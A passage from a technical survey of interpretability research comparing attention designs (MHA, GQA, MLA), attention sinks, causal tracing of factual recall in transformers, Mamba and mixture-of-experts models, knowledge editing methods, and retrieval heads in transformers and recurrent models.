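Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and prompt format. Pythia's developers trained each model on about 300 billion tokens, while Qwen2.5's used up to 18 trillion. Training on up to sixty times as much text may change how a model organises its knowledge, whatever kind of attention it has.

Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in how they arrange the parts of a layer. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel on the same input vector. In Qwen2.5, the feed-forward part runs after attention, and its input includes attention's output. Damage to attention in layer 0 therefore affects that layer's feed-forward part in Qwen2.5 but not in Pythia. This difference is unrelated to sharing keys and values, but it alone could make layer 0 look more important in Qwen2.5.

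If sharing keys and values itself created single-layer bottlenecks, they should appear in other GQA models. The evidence is patchy, but it doesn't suggest a general rule. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found prominent induction heads in layers 4, 15, 17 and 22 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, each with 8 query heads and 4 KV heads. The strongest had an induction score of 0.94.

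*HydraHead* (2026) studied retrieval in Qwen3-1.7B, a later GQA model from the same developer as Qwen2.5. Ablating the four or five heads most important for retrieval, about 1% of the model's 448, made it fail to find a planted sentence in a long text. Ablating the same number of random heads did much less harm. The important heads were scattered across layers, so a function in a GQA model can depend on very few heads without being confined to one layer. Results for factual recall in Llama models, which also use GQA, differ from those in Qwen models.

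### An opposite result, and its labels

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, also compared MHA and GQA models by removing heads. They took 30 problems that each model had answered correctly, set the output of one head at a time to zero at three depths, and counted how many answers changed. Removing the head with the largest effect changed between 43% and 63% of the answers in the four models they list as MHA, and 20% in the two they list as GQA. They conclude that the two designs distribute computation differently and warn that findings from MHA models may not carry over to GQA models.

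Usama and Chang's result looks like the reverse of Venkatesh's, since their MHA models depend more on single heads, but they mislabel three of the four models in that group. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which both papers study, and Qwen2.5-3B use GQA. In the first-generation Gemma-2B (Gemma-1-2B in their table), all eight query heads of a layer share one KV head. Only SmolLM2-1.7B seems to belong in the MHA group.

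| Model | Label in the paper | Query heads per KV head | Answers changed by the most damaging head |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | MHA | 1 | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | GQA | 2 | 6 of 30 (20.0%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GQA | 3 | 6 of 30 (20.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MHA | 6 | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |
| Gemma-1-2B | MHA | 8 | 13 of 30 (43.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MHA | 8 | 13 of 30 (43.3%) |

With the labels corrected, the contrast disappears. One MHA model remains, and its score falls inside the range of the GQA models.

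The pattern is different among the five models that share keys and values, where the three with the most query heads per KV head are also the most sensitive to losing one head. Usama and Chang set each head's output to zero, which removes a single query head and leaves the shared keys and values intact, so damage to those keys and values can't explain the sensitivity. Heavy sharing might instead cause models to learn to rely on fewer query heads.

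Five models and 30 problems are limited evidence for this, though, and two of the three sensitive models come from the same family. The maximum also depends on how many heads there are to test, and SmolLM2-1.7B has 32 per layer while the Gemma models have 8. Each Gemma head is also a larger part of its layer. Usama and Chang acknowledge that removing a whole head disturbs the residual stream broadly, so the numbers reflect a head's general importance rather than its role in any particular task.

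The two papers do agree that Qwen2.5-1.5B is unusually sensitive to losing a head. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B are less sensitive, although they also use GQA. The sensitivity therefore looks more like a property of Qwen, or perhaps of very heavy sharing, than of GQA in general.

### One result, counted three ways

A study of long-text retrieval comes closer to a fair comparison and shows how much the unit matters. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, wanted to save memory by finding the heads that don't need distant tokens. They gave each KV head an adjustable number α between 0 and 1 and mixed two kinds of attention:

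output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × attention to the first and most recent tokens only

Xiao and colleagues hid ten random 32-word passkeys in a long text and trained only the α values, to keep the model's internal activity close to normal while it recalled the passkeys. A penalty pushed every α towards zero. They call the KV heads whose α stayed high retrieval heads, because retrieval depends on them.

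Llama-2-7B, an MHA model, kept about the same accuracy on a retrieval test when only 25% of its KV heads had full attention. Llama-3-8B, a GQA model, needed full attention in 50% of its KV heads. Both have 32 layers with 32 query heads each, but Llama-3-8B has only 8 KV heads per layer.

| Way of counting | Llama-2-7B (MHA) | Llama-3-8B (GQA) | Looks more concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of KV heads | 25% | 50% | MHA |
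| Number of KV heads | 256 of 1,024 | 128 of 256 | GQA |
| Query heads they serve | 256 of 1,024 | 512 of 1,024 | MHA |

The same experiment could lead to different conclusions depending on which of these rows a paper reports. The last row overstates the number of query heads needed for retrieval in Llama-3-8B, because a KV head must keep its distant tokens if even one of its four query heads uses them.

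If 25% of the query heads in Llama-3-8B did retrieval, as in Llama-2-7B, and were distributed at random, the chance that a group of four contained none of them would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so 68% of the KV heads would need full attention. The actual figure was 50%. Either fewer query heads do retrieval in the GQA model, or the retrieval heads tend to fall in the same groups. Both would be a mild form of concentration. But this is weak evidence at most, because the percentages are budgets that were sufficient, not exact counts of heads, and Llama 3 had much more training data than Llama 2.

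### Latent attention and sliding windows

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) shares more than GQA, because every head in a layer builds its keys and values from the same compressed vector. If shared parts create bottlenecks, the bottlenecks in MLA models should be strong.

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, looked for induction heads in a 114-million-parameter MLA model that they trained themselves. They scored all 192 heads on short passages from children's stories. They found five induction heads, all in layer 12 of 24, whereas earlier work on MHA models had found them in several layers. They suggest that the shared vector pushes these heads into the same layer, because each needs matching keys and values.

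The reasoning is not very convincing. Every layer has its own compressed vector, so an induction head in layer 10 gets matching keys and values just as easily as one in layer 12. The design gives no advantage to putting all the induction heads in the same layer. The evidence is also weak, as S and colleagues make clear. They trained one model once and had no MHA model trained on the same data to compare it with. The five heads had low induction scores, between 0.19 and 0.25, although a head has fewer chances to show the pattern in stories than in repeated random sequences. They ablated none of the heads, so they don't know whether the model depends on layer 12.

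In layer 12 of their MLA model, a probe on the compressed vector detected whether a token named a character with 95.5% accuracy, the same accuracy as a probe on the full residual stream. But a probe on the compressed vector could place the token in the correct one of 16 position ranges only 21.7% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. MLA has a separate channel for position that bypasses the compressed vector, and the model seems to use it. A head that attends to the previous token would rely mostly on the position channel, while one that attends to a matching word would rely on the compressed vector. Removing the compressed vector would therefore hurt some functions much more than others, even though every head in the layer shares it.

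There is very little circuit research on sliding-window attention. A head with a window of 1,024 tokens can't directly fetch a name from 5,000 tokens back, so a layer with full attention has to do it, or several layers have to pass the name along.

Some recent models also share keys and values between layers. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) notes that Gemma-4-E2B does this across its last 20 layers and Gemma-4-E4B across its last 18, so these late layers use keys that an earlier layer computed. If a head in layer 30 of such a model looks up a name, its query comes from layer 30 but the keys come from a much earlier layer, so it is only partly correct to say that the lookup happens in layer 30.

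### Attention sinks and idle heads

A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Many heads deal with this by attending to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call this an attention sink. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, showed that the sink works as a gate. If A is the weight on the first token, then

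head output ≈ (1 − A) × weighted average of the other tokens' values

A head with A = 0.9 contributes at a tenth of its full strength. The average of 1 − A over many tokens measures how active each head is.

By this measure, Fu and colleagues found that some heads stay active across texts while many others do little, both in Llama-3.1-8B and in models that handle the sink in other ways. They also trained models of 0.6 to 2 billion parameters from scratch with three versions of attention: ordinary attention, attention with a learned sink in place of the first token, and attention with an explicit gate on each head. In all three, the unevenness between heads grew during training and then levelled off. Adding a training penalty for unevenness spread activity over more heads and improved the models' performance.

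The measure doesn't identify which function a head performs, but the experiment shows that the number of active heads can change a lot when only the training objective changes. This matters for Venkatesh's argument because Pythia and Qwen2.5 were trained very differently, so a difference in concentration between them could come from their training.

One comparison might suggest that the sinks themselves depend on sharing. *Irminsul* (2026) measured the share of attention going to the start of the sequence from text at different distances. As distance increased, the share fell only from 0.61 to 0.50 in Qwen3-32B, which uses GQA, and from 0.48 to 0.42 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses MLA. It fell from 0.23 to 0.008 in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which uses MHA.

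This is weak evidence because it covers only one model of each type, and other MHA models contradict it, since GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B both have strong sinks. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the sink in Llama-3-8B, which uses GQA, begins the same way as in Llama 2, at the point where the first token's vector suddenly becomes very large. Sun and colleagues attribute sinks mainly to the dimensions of the attention space and the lengths of the training texts.

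Different models can also produce attention sinks through different mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identified the components that produce the sink in GPT-2, and noted that each of them is unnecessary in some other model that still has sinks. Models that share a behaviour therefore may not share a mechanism, even when the behaviour is as simple as attending to the first token.

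### The missing experiment

The direct way to answer this question would be to train the same model several times, changing only the number of KV heads, and compare the circuits, counting query heads in every version. No published study appears to have done this. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention variants, bases its discussion of interpretability on older findings about induction heads and BERT, an early language model from Google.

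*Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) describes a series of models with 32 query heads and different numbers of KV heads, each trained on 75 billion tokens. The models were trained for other reasons, but they are almost exactly what a study of concentration would need. The paper compares them only on how well they predict text.

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, trained three 130-million-parameter models on the same 2.2 billion tokens, one with MHA and two with different versions of MLA. They examined the matrix that combines the query and key weights in each layer. In the MHA model, a few dominant directions held about 70% of the matrix's total strength, and the effect was sharpest in a middle layer. In the version of MLA that handles position separately, as DeepSeek's does, the figure was under 30% and no layer stood out. These two models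 predicted text almost equally well, with perplexities of 26.89 and 26.86.

Changing the attention design can therefore change how a model's weights are organised without changing its performance. In this comparison, the design with more sharing was less concentrated. But the result is about directions in weight matrices, which may have little to do with how many heads a task needs, and the comparison is less exact because the matrices had different shapes in the two designs. Still, it shows that we can't safely assume whether more sharing will increase or decrease concentration.

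Designers of new attention variants tend to assume that sharing keys and values makes heads more alike. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) says that larger groups reduce the diversity of attention. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) adds that the keys and values of different heads already overlap heavily in MHA, although the small differences between them remain important. If that is right, GQA reduces the independence of heads less than its design suggests, and its effect on circuits might be modest.

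Converting a trained model would also take less compute than training models from scratch. A researcher could locate a circuit in a trained MHA model, convert the model to GQA with a little extra training, as Ainslie and colleagues did, and then look for the circuit again, using the same data and tokenizer throughout. To separate the effect of sharing from that of the extra training, the researcher would need to give a copy of the original model the same extra training while keeping its keys and values separate.

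## Are facts recalled in the same place in every architecture?

The standard account of where a language model recalls facts comes from studies of GPT-2 and its relatives. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing on these models and found the strongest effects in early and middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues added a second stage in 2023. As Sen Sharma and colleagues summarise it, the feed-forward layers first add many facts about the subject to the vector at the end of its name. In later layers, attention at the end of the prompt picks out the fact that answers the question.

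### Tracing one fact

A model should complete the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball". Causal tracing is activation patching in the denoising direction, and it takes three runs:

1. Clean run. The researcher saves the activity of every component at every token.
2. Corrupted run. The researcher damages the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the codes for the subject's tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped in another name, Pelé, which changes the answer to "soccer".
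3. Patched run. The researcher repeats the corrupted run, but restores one component at one token to its clean value.

The score is called the indirect effect:

IE = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where each p is the probability of "basketball" in that run. Suppose it is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the patched run. The indirect effect is then 0.45/0.75 = 0.6, so restoring this one component recovered 60% of what the corruption took away. Averaging over many facts gives a map of the layers and tokens where restoration helps.

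The map shows which activity can bring a fact back, but not which weights store it. Adding noise can put a model into a state that no real text would produce. Swapping names avoids this. The map is also coarse, because restoring a single attention or feed-forward layer in Pythia-2.8B had almost no visible effect, and Sen Sharma and colleagues instead restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, nearly a third of the model.

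### Seventeen transformers

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 transformers from the GPT, Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families. For each model, they used 100 facts that the model completed correctly. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1.

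In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring the early feed-forward layers at the end of the subject helped most, as the standard account predicts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, the early attention layers had unusually large effects.

Restoration tests whether a component is sufficient, so Choe and colleagues added two tests of whether it is necessary. In the severing test, they restored the whole vector at the last subject token, which brings the answer back, but held the attention or feed-forward output at its corrupted value in the layers where the effect was most concentrated. If the recovery shrinks, it depended on that component. In the knockout test, they set the attention or feed-forward output at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's 50 highest-scoring tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia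 passages about the subject.

| Model | Restoration points to | Recovery lost by severing attention | Recovery lost by severing feed-forward | Knockout points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | feed-forward | 31.32% | 69.52% | feed-forward |
| Llama-3.2-1B | feed-forward | 10.82% | 89.40% | feed-forward |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | attention | 8.25% | 83.55% | attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | attention | −0.14% | 83.60% | attention |

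### Why the tests disagreed about Qwen

Judged by severing alone, Qwen looks much like Llama, and GPT-2 XL relies most on attention. Choe and colleagues attribute these results to a limitation of the severing test. They argue that information can take another route when one attention route is blocked, but can't bypass a blocked feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. They trust the knockout test more because it removes the attention output completely, and its results matched those from restoration.

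A more specific reason may be that the severing test restores only one token, "Jordan", and leaves "Michael" corrupted. Attention at "Jordan" still reads corrupted information from "Michael", so replacing its output with the corrupted version changes little. The feed-forward layer at "Jordan" works from the restored vector, so severing it removes much more. If this is right, the test underestimates attention's role in every model whenever the subject has several tokens.

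The knockout test has a different weakness. Attention carries information from "Michael" to the next word, "Jordan". Without that information, the model might produce words about the country of Jordan, and its score would fall even if the feed-forward layers still held every fact about the player.

Choe and colleagues partly checked this by repeating the restoration test on 100 prompts whose subjects were a single token, so there was no name to piece together. Early attention still mattered more in the Qwen and DeepSeek models than in the GPT models, so piecing names together can't be the whole explanation, although they don't report the knockout test for these prompts. The token just after the subject also became more important in all the models, so recall is apparently less tied to the end of the subject's name when the name is very short.

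### One model family against the rest

In their abstract, Choe and colleagues attribute the contrast to "architectural variations", but their comparisons don't identify which variation is responsible. GQA doesn't explain the contrast, because the Llama and Qwen models both use it, yet the Llama models mostly follow the GPT pattern. The number of attention heads doesn't explain it either. Qwen2.5-1.5B (336 heads) and Qwen2.5-14B (1,920) both rely on early attention, while GPT-2 XL (1,200) and Llama-3.1-8B (1,024) fall between them. Nor do the width of the feed-forward layers and the size of the vocabulary explain it. Choe and colleagues ultimately suggest a mixture of design and training.

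The DeepSeek model began as Qwen2.5 and has the same architecture, so it isn't independent evidence. DeepSeek also gave Llama-3.1-8B the same kind of further training, and that model kept the Llama pattern. Training on reasoning text therefore didn't move factual recall, at least in these two cases. Each model inherited both its architecture and the weights from its original training, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

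Some models differ from the rest of their family. Early attention had a clear effect in GPT-2 Large. In Llama-3.2-3B, restoration showed no clear effect of attention, but knocking out early attention caused a clear drop. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results, and the 14-billion-parameter one relied on both components.

The early-attention effect in Qwen is probably real, because a second group also found it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, traced 1,000 prompts through Qwen2.5-7B. They found strong effects from attention in roughly the first five layers, at the middle and last tokens of the subject, and from feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. From these traces, they attributed about 30% of the total effect to attention in Qwen, compared with 10% in Mistral-7B, which also uses GQA. This is loosely consistent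 with Venkatesh's finding that recall in the larger Qwen2.5 models depends on a KV head in layer 0. But it also suggests that feed-forward layers account for most of the effect in Qwen, and that GQA alone doesn't produce the pattern.

Unlike Llama, Qwen2.5 adds constant terms to its queries, keys and values, a difference that Choe and colleagues didn't examine. Qwen3 dropped these terms, so tracing the same facts in Qwen3 would be an easy first check of whether they matter, although its training data changed too.

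### Recall without feed-forward layers

Mamba is a harder test of the standard account because it has no feed-forward layers to hold the facts. Each of its blocks has two paths. The recurrent path brings in information from earlier tokens through a short convolution and the recurrent state, while the gate path uses only the current token. If s and g are the outputs of the two paths, the block adds

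o = W_o (s ⊗ g)

to the residual stream, where ⊗ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and W_o is the output matrix.

Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts through Mamba-2.8B and through Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size. In both models, restoring the residual stream helped at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. The shift between these two sites was abrupt in Mamba and more gradual in Pythia. In Mamba, restoring the vector at the end of the subject could recover the answer up to layer 46 of 64. After that, it had almost no effect, and restoring the vector at the end of the prompt recovered the answer completely.

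In Mamba, the recurrent path mattered only at the end of the prompt, much like attention in GPT models. In Pythia, the output of the feed-forward layers has an effect at the end of the subject but not at the end of the prompt. No part of a Mamba block clearly showed this pattern. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak.

In the severing experiments, the output matrix, W_o, appeared to be the most important part of the block at the end of the subject. This result is partly guaranteed, because severing the output of W_o also cuts off both paths that feed it. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to isolate the matrix's own effect by subtracting the effects of the two paths, and a substantial effect remained. But the block multiplies the paths together, so restoring both can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each alone. The remaining effect may therefore come from the combination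 of the two paths rather than from the matrix.

Mamba and Pythia also seem to read out facts in a similar way. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced all the computation between the subject's vector and the answer with a single linear map for each type of fact, such as a country's capital. These maps gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of the 26 types in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

So recall happens at the same token in both designs, which supports the task view, but in different components, which supports the architecture view.

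### From the subject to the end of the prompt

Once a model has recognised the subject, information about it has to reach the last token, where the model produces the answer. In a transformer, researchers can test this with attention knockout, which sets the attention weight between two chosen tokens to zero. Sen Sharma and colleagues found it difficult to block information between two tokens in Mamba because its convolution mixes each token into the next three before the recurrent state receives them. Instead, they replaced a token's input to the recurrent path with an average value, which blocked information from that token to all later ones.

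Cutting off the subject lowered the probability of the right answer at two depths. The early drop probably reflects the model putting the name together. The later drop, in layers 43 to 48, matches the layers where the answer moves to the end of the prompt.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut individual connections after all. Their method uses the fact that a recurrent layer has an implicit weight for every pair of tokens. For the simple gated layer described earlier, in which Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ, writing out the sum gives

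oₜ = Σₛ (αₛ₊₁ ⋯ αₜ)(kₛ · qₜ) vₛ

The two factors in front of vₛ act as an attention weight, and researchers can set them to zero for one pair of tokens. The convolution can still pass information between tokens, so the method may underestimate some effects. Endy and colleagues cut connections in nine consecutive layers at a time and used 672 facts that all the main models completed correctly.

| Connection to the last token | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
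|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | needed in late-middle layers | needed in late-middle layers | needed in late-middle layers |
| From the words that state the relation | needed in late layers | needed in late layers | needed in very early layers |
| From the last token itself | needed in late layers | little effect | little effect |
| From the first token | little effect | little effect | clear effect |

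The first row also held for Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon-Mamba, a Mamba-1 model from a different developer, so it is the best evidence that all these designs share one part of factual recall. Some of the differences seem to follow the architecture. Falcon-Mamba also depends on its last token, as the original Mamba-1 models do, while Mamba-2, which comes from the creators of Mamba-1, does not. The first token's effect in transformers is probably the attention sink.

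The late-layer results for Mamba call for caution. When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Removing information shouldn't normally make a model almost certain, and they don't explain why it did. The cut may be distorting the output of the final layers as well as removing a step in recall. Cutting off the relation words produced a similar rise after an initial drop, so it isn't clear how Mamba uses those words in its late layers.

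The two Mamba studies also seem to disagree about when the relation words matter, possibly because they used different tests. Sen Sharma and colleagues cut off the words outside the subject from every later token and found that these words mattered most in the early-middle layers. Endy and colleagues cut them off only from the last token. Both results could be right if information about the relation passes first to the tokens in between and reaches the last token later.

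Endy and colleagues also tested which of Mamba's channels carry the subject to the last token. Removing the third of the channels that retain information longest did nearly as much damage as removing them all, while removing the third that lose it fastest did almost no damage. Mamba's design nearly guarantees this result, because a channel that loses information within a few tokens can't carry the subject any further than that.

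### Experts and hybrids

In a mixture of experts (MoE), a fact could depend on one expert or on several. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) says that the facts a dense model stores in its feed-forward layers are spread across the experts in an MoE, but it takes this claim from earlier work. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested part of the claim by tracing facts through Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, and Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8.

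Researchers corrupted the subject with noise, then restored the original output of one expert layer at the last token of the prompt. The score was the logit of the right answer minus that of a false one. They chose the best layer for each model on 128 facts and tested it on another 128. In Qwen3, this was layer 44 of 48, where restoration raised the score by 0.90 on average. Restoring only expert 69 in that layer raised it by 0.46. Restoring the same expert with its activity from a different fact had no benefit, so the expert's contribution was specific to the fact.

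In Mixtral, no single expert stood out in the same way. The expert that did best on the first set of facts did worse on the second set than the expert running alongside it. Restoring both worked better than restoring other pairs. Finding the right layer in an MoE model therefore doesn't guarantee that a single expert in it is responsible.

Even in Qwen3, restoring expert 69 had only a partial effect and never made the right answer the model's top choice. In Lu and colleagues' breakdown by type of fact, the expert helped a lot with citizenship, headquarters and places of work, but hardly at all with musical or film genres or the positions that athletes play. The expert may therefore mainly help the model produce the names of places rather than recall facts in general, though the breakdown included only five to nine facts of each type.

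These results don't show where MoE models recall facts about a subject, because Lu and colleagues intervened only at the last token of the prompt. In the standard account, recall happens earlier, at the end of the subject's name. Testing whether this holds for MoE models would require restoring experts at the subject's tokens too.

There seems to be no comparable study of factual recall in hybrid models. Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 have a feed-forward or expert layer after every attention or recurrent layer, so they may well recall facts as transformers do. It is less clear whether information about the subject reaches the last token through the few attention layers or through the recurrent ones. Endy and colleagues' method could test this, since it can cut the same connection in either type of layer.

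### Does finding a fact help to change it?

One reason to locate facts is to edit them. ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced along with causal tracing, treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value for each key. Suppose a researcher wants a model to complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". The key k is the vector that enters W at the last token of "Macron". The researcher searches for a value v that would make the model answer "England", then changes W so that it returns v for that key. In its simplest form the change is

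Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new matrix W + Δ returns exactly v for the key k, and its output for any input at right angles to k stays the same. ROME uses a refined version of this update that disturbs other facts less. Gated DeltaNet uses the same arithmetic to overwrite items in its state, but ROME permanently changes the weights.

Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to Mamba, using 2,000 facts. They scored each edit on whether the model gave the new answer, still gave it when they reworded the prompt, and kept similar facts unchanged. Edits worked in a wide range of early and middle layers and in any of three matrices, but worked best in the output matrix. Edits to the output and gate matrices became less effective after about layer 43, close to where the model moves information about the subject to the end of the prompt. Edits after that point probably come too late to affect the last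 token.

Tracing gives a rough limit on how late an edit can be, but within that limit it seems to be a poor guide to where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in edit success once the choice of layer was taken into account. An edit can succeed away from the layers that tracing identifies because it doesn't have to find and remove the old fact. It can add a stronger signal anywhere that later layers will use it.

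The experiments on Qwen2.5 point the same way. Choe and colleagues recommend that editors of Qwen models focus more on attention than on feed-forward layers. Liu and colleagues built an editor that changes both, and compared it with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes only feed-forward layers. For batches of 100, 300 and 500 edits on a standard question-answering dataset, the success rates were:

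| Model | Attention's share of the traced effect | Feed-forward only (MEMIT) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 30% | 95.4%, 91.4%, 91.1% | 97.0%, 94.0%, 92.1% |
| Mistral-7B | about 10% | 91.7%, 84.3%, 83.6% | 92.7%, 87.8%, 86.2% |

Editing only the feed-forward layers already worked more than 90% of the time in Qwen. Editing attention as well raised success by 1 to 2.5 points in Qwen and by 1 to 3.5 points in Mistral, where tracing had shown a much smaller role for attention. If tracing were a good guide to editing, Qwen should have gained more.

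Testing an edit only on its original prompt can also overstate how well it works. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that edits often work less well when people ask natural questions, when the model answers freely, or when researchers make many edits in a row.

Editing one layer of an MoE model alters the vectors that reach later routers, which may then choose different experts. Dense models don't have this problem. In *MoEEdit*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the chosen experts changed in Qwen3-30B-A3B after 1,000 edits. For each token, they calculated the overlap as the number of experts chosen both before and after editing, divided by the number chosen at either time. With editing methods designed for dense models, the overlap in later layers fell to between 16% and 54%.

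Gu and colleagues' own method restricts each expert's update to directions that a set of unrelated prompts hardly uses, so the vectors for those prompts barely change. It kept the overlap at 87% to 90%, so on average less than one of a token's eight experts changed. The edits succeeded on 99% of the original prompts and 94% of reworded ones. In GPT-OSS-20B, they succeeded on 96% of the original prompts but only 44% of reworded ones, so many edits there depended on the exact wording.

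In the routing experiment, Gu and colleagues edited layers 3 to 7 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, while Lu and colleagues' tracing pointed to layer 44 of the base version of the same model. The two results are compatible, because Lu and colleagues looked only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. But a researcher who took successful editing or restoration as proof of where a fact is stored would place it at opposite ends of the network depending on the method.

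## How recurrent models retrieve information from the prompt

A model also has to retrieve information that isn't in its weights, such as a phone number given earlier in the prompt. A recurrent layer can't look back at individual tokens as attention does. Mamba models can still retrieve information from the prompt, but less reliably than transformers. Mamba may use a different algorithm from transformers, or run the same algorithm in different parts of the model.

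Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in large transformers and large recurrent models. In a study of much smaller models, the two architectures at first seemed to work differently.

### One multiple-choice question

Suppose a model has to identify the central node of an 802.11 wireless network. The options are A. WPA, B. Access Point, C. WAP and D. Access Port, each on its own line, followed by "Answer:". The model has to output "B", so it must know that the answer is an access point and also find the letter that goes with that option.

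Llama-3.1-8B does this in two steps:

1. Gather. Each option ends with a line break, which is a token. At each line break, head 22 of layer 16 attends to the tokens of that option and copies information from them. The second line break then holds information about both "B" and "Access Point".
2. Aggregate. At the end of the prompt, head 24 of layer 17 attends to the four line breaks. It gives the second one the most weight and copies from it, which raises the logit of "B".

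If gᵢ is the summary of option i and aᵢ is the weight it receives, the aggregate head copies from

a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + a₄g₄

When the head works well, a₂ is close to 1 and the other weights are close to 0.

Earlier research had described a similar pair of heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter transformer from DeepMind. Bick and colleagues showed that the pair is used for more than multiple-choice questions, and that recurrent models also have a version of it. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) illustrates the same steps with a dictionary. In the line "scallops:50", a gather head moves the word and the number into the line break, where an aggregate head can retrieve them later.

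The mechanism closely resembles induction, in which a circuit also joins related tokens before looking one of them up. However, an induction circuit joins a token only with the one before it, while a gather head summarises a whole option.

### Removing the heads

To find these heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of each model, one at a time. Scores fell steadily on knowledge tests that don't ask for a letter as the answer. The score on MMLU, where guessing would get 25%, held up until they removed one particular layer, then collapsed. They next cut each model off just after that layer and switched off every head in the last two remaining layers except the suspected ones. Finally, they removed the suspected heads as well.

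| Heads left on in the last two layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Removing either head from the pruned Llama lowers its MMLU score to chance, but its score on the knowledge tests stays at about 39%. The full model scores 69% on the knowledge tests but hardly any higher than the pruned model on MMLU. MMLU scores for these models therefore seem to depend more on retrieval than on stored knowledge.

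With only one of the two stages, Llamba and Falcon-Mamba still score between 36% and 42%, so the table doesn't support Bick and colleagues' description of the drops in the recurrent models as near-random. Each stage is partly useful without the other, perhaps because other components do some of the same work.

Bick and colleagues also tested the attention patterns. They let the gather heads read only within each option and the aggregate heads read only the summaries. For the recurrent models, they restricted the implicit weights between pairs of tokens. All three pruned models kept their accuracy, which is good evidence that the two steps are sufficient for this task.

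Retrieval looks more concentrated in the pruned Llama than it normally is, because the other heads in those two layers are already turned off. Bick and colleagues tested the full model on retrieval from a dictionary of 20 entries. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head, so other heads can do much of the retrieval.

When the prompt didn't end with a space, removing single heads had clear effects with only 20 to 30 dictionary entries. Adding a space at the end meant that similar effects appeared only in much longer dictionaries. Bick and colleagues suspect that the space makes the model spread retrieval over more heads.

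How important retrieval heads appear also depends on the format of the question. Switching off 30 of them in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a set of science questions from 54.9% to 47.9% when the researchers scored the full text of each answer, and from 84.3% to 53.6% when they put the same questions in a chat format.

### Why recurrent heads blur

Llama's gather and aggregate heads attend sharply to the relevant tokens. In the recurrent models, gather heads' attention extends past the boundaries between options, and aggregate heads also attend to tokens next to the line breaks. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent state, which changes continuously as it compresses the text.

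The arithmetic helps explain why. In the simple gated layer described earlier, the implicit weight between two tokens is their match score, kₛ · qₜ, multiplied by the decay in between. Softmax attention instead exponentiates its match scores, which exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose the right summary has a match score of 4 and the other three have scores of 2. Softmax gives the right one e⁴/(e⁴ + 3e²), or about 71% of the weight. Without the exponential, and ignoring decay, it gets 4/(4 + 6), or 40%.

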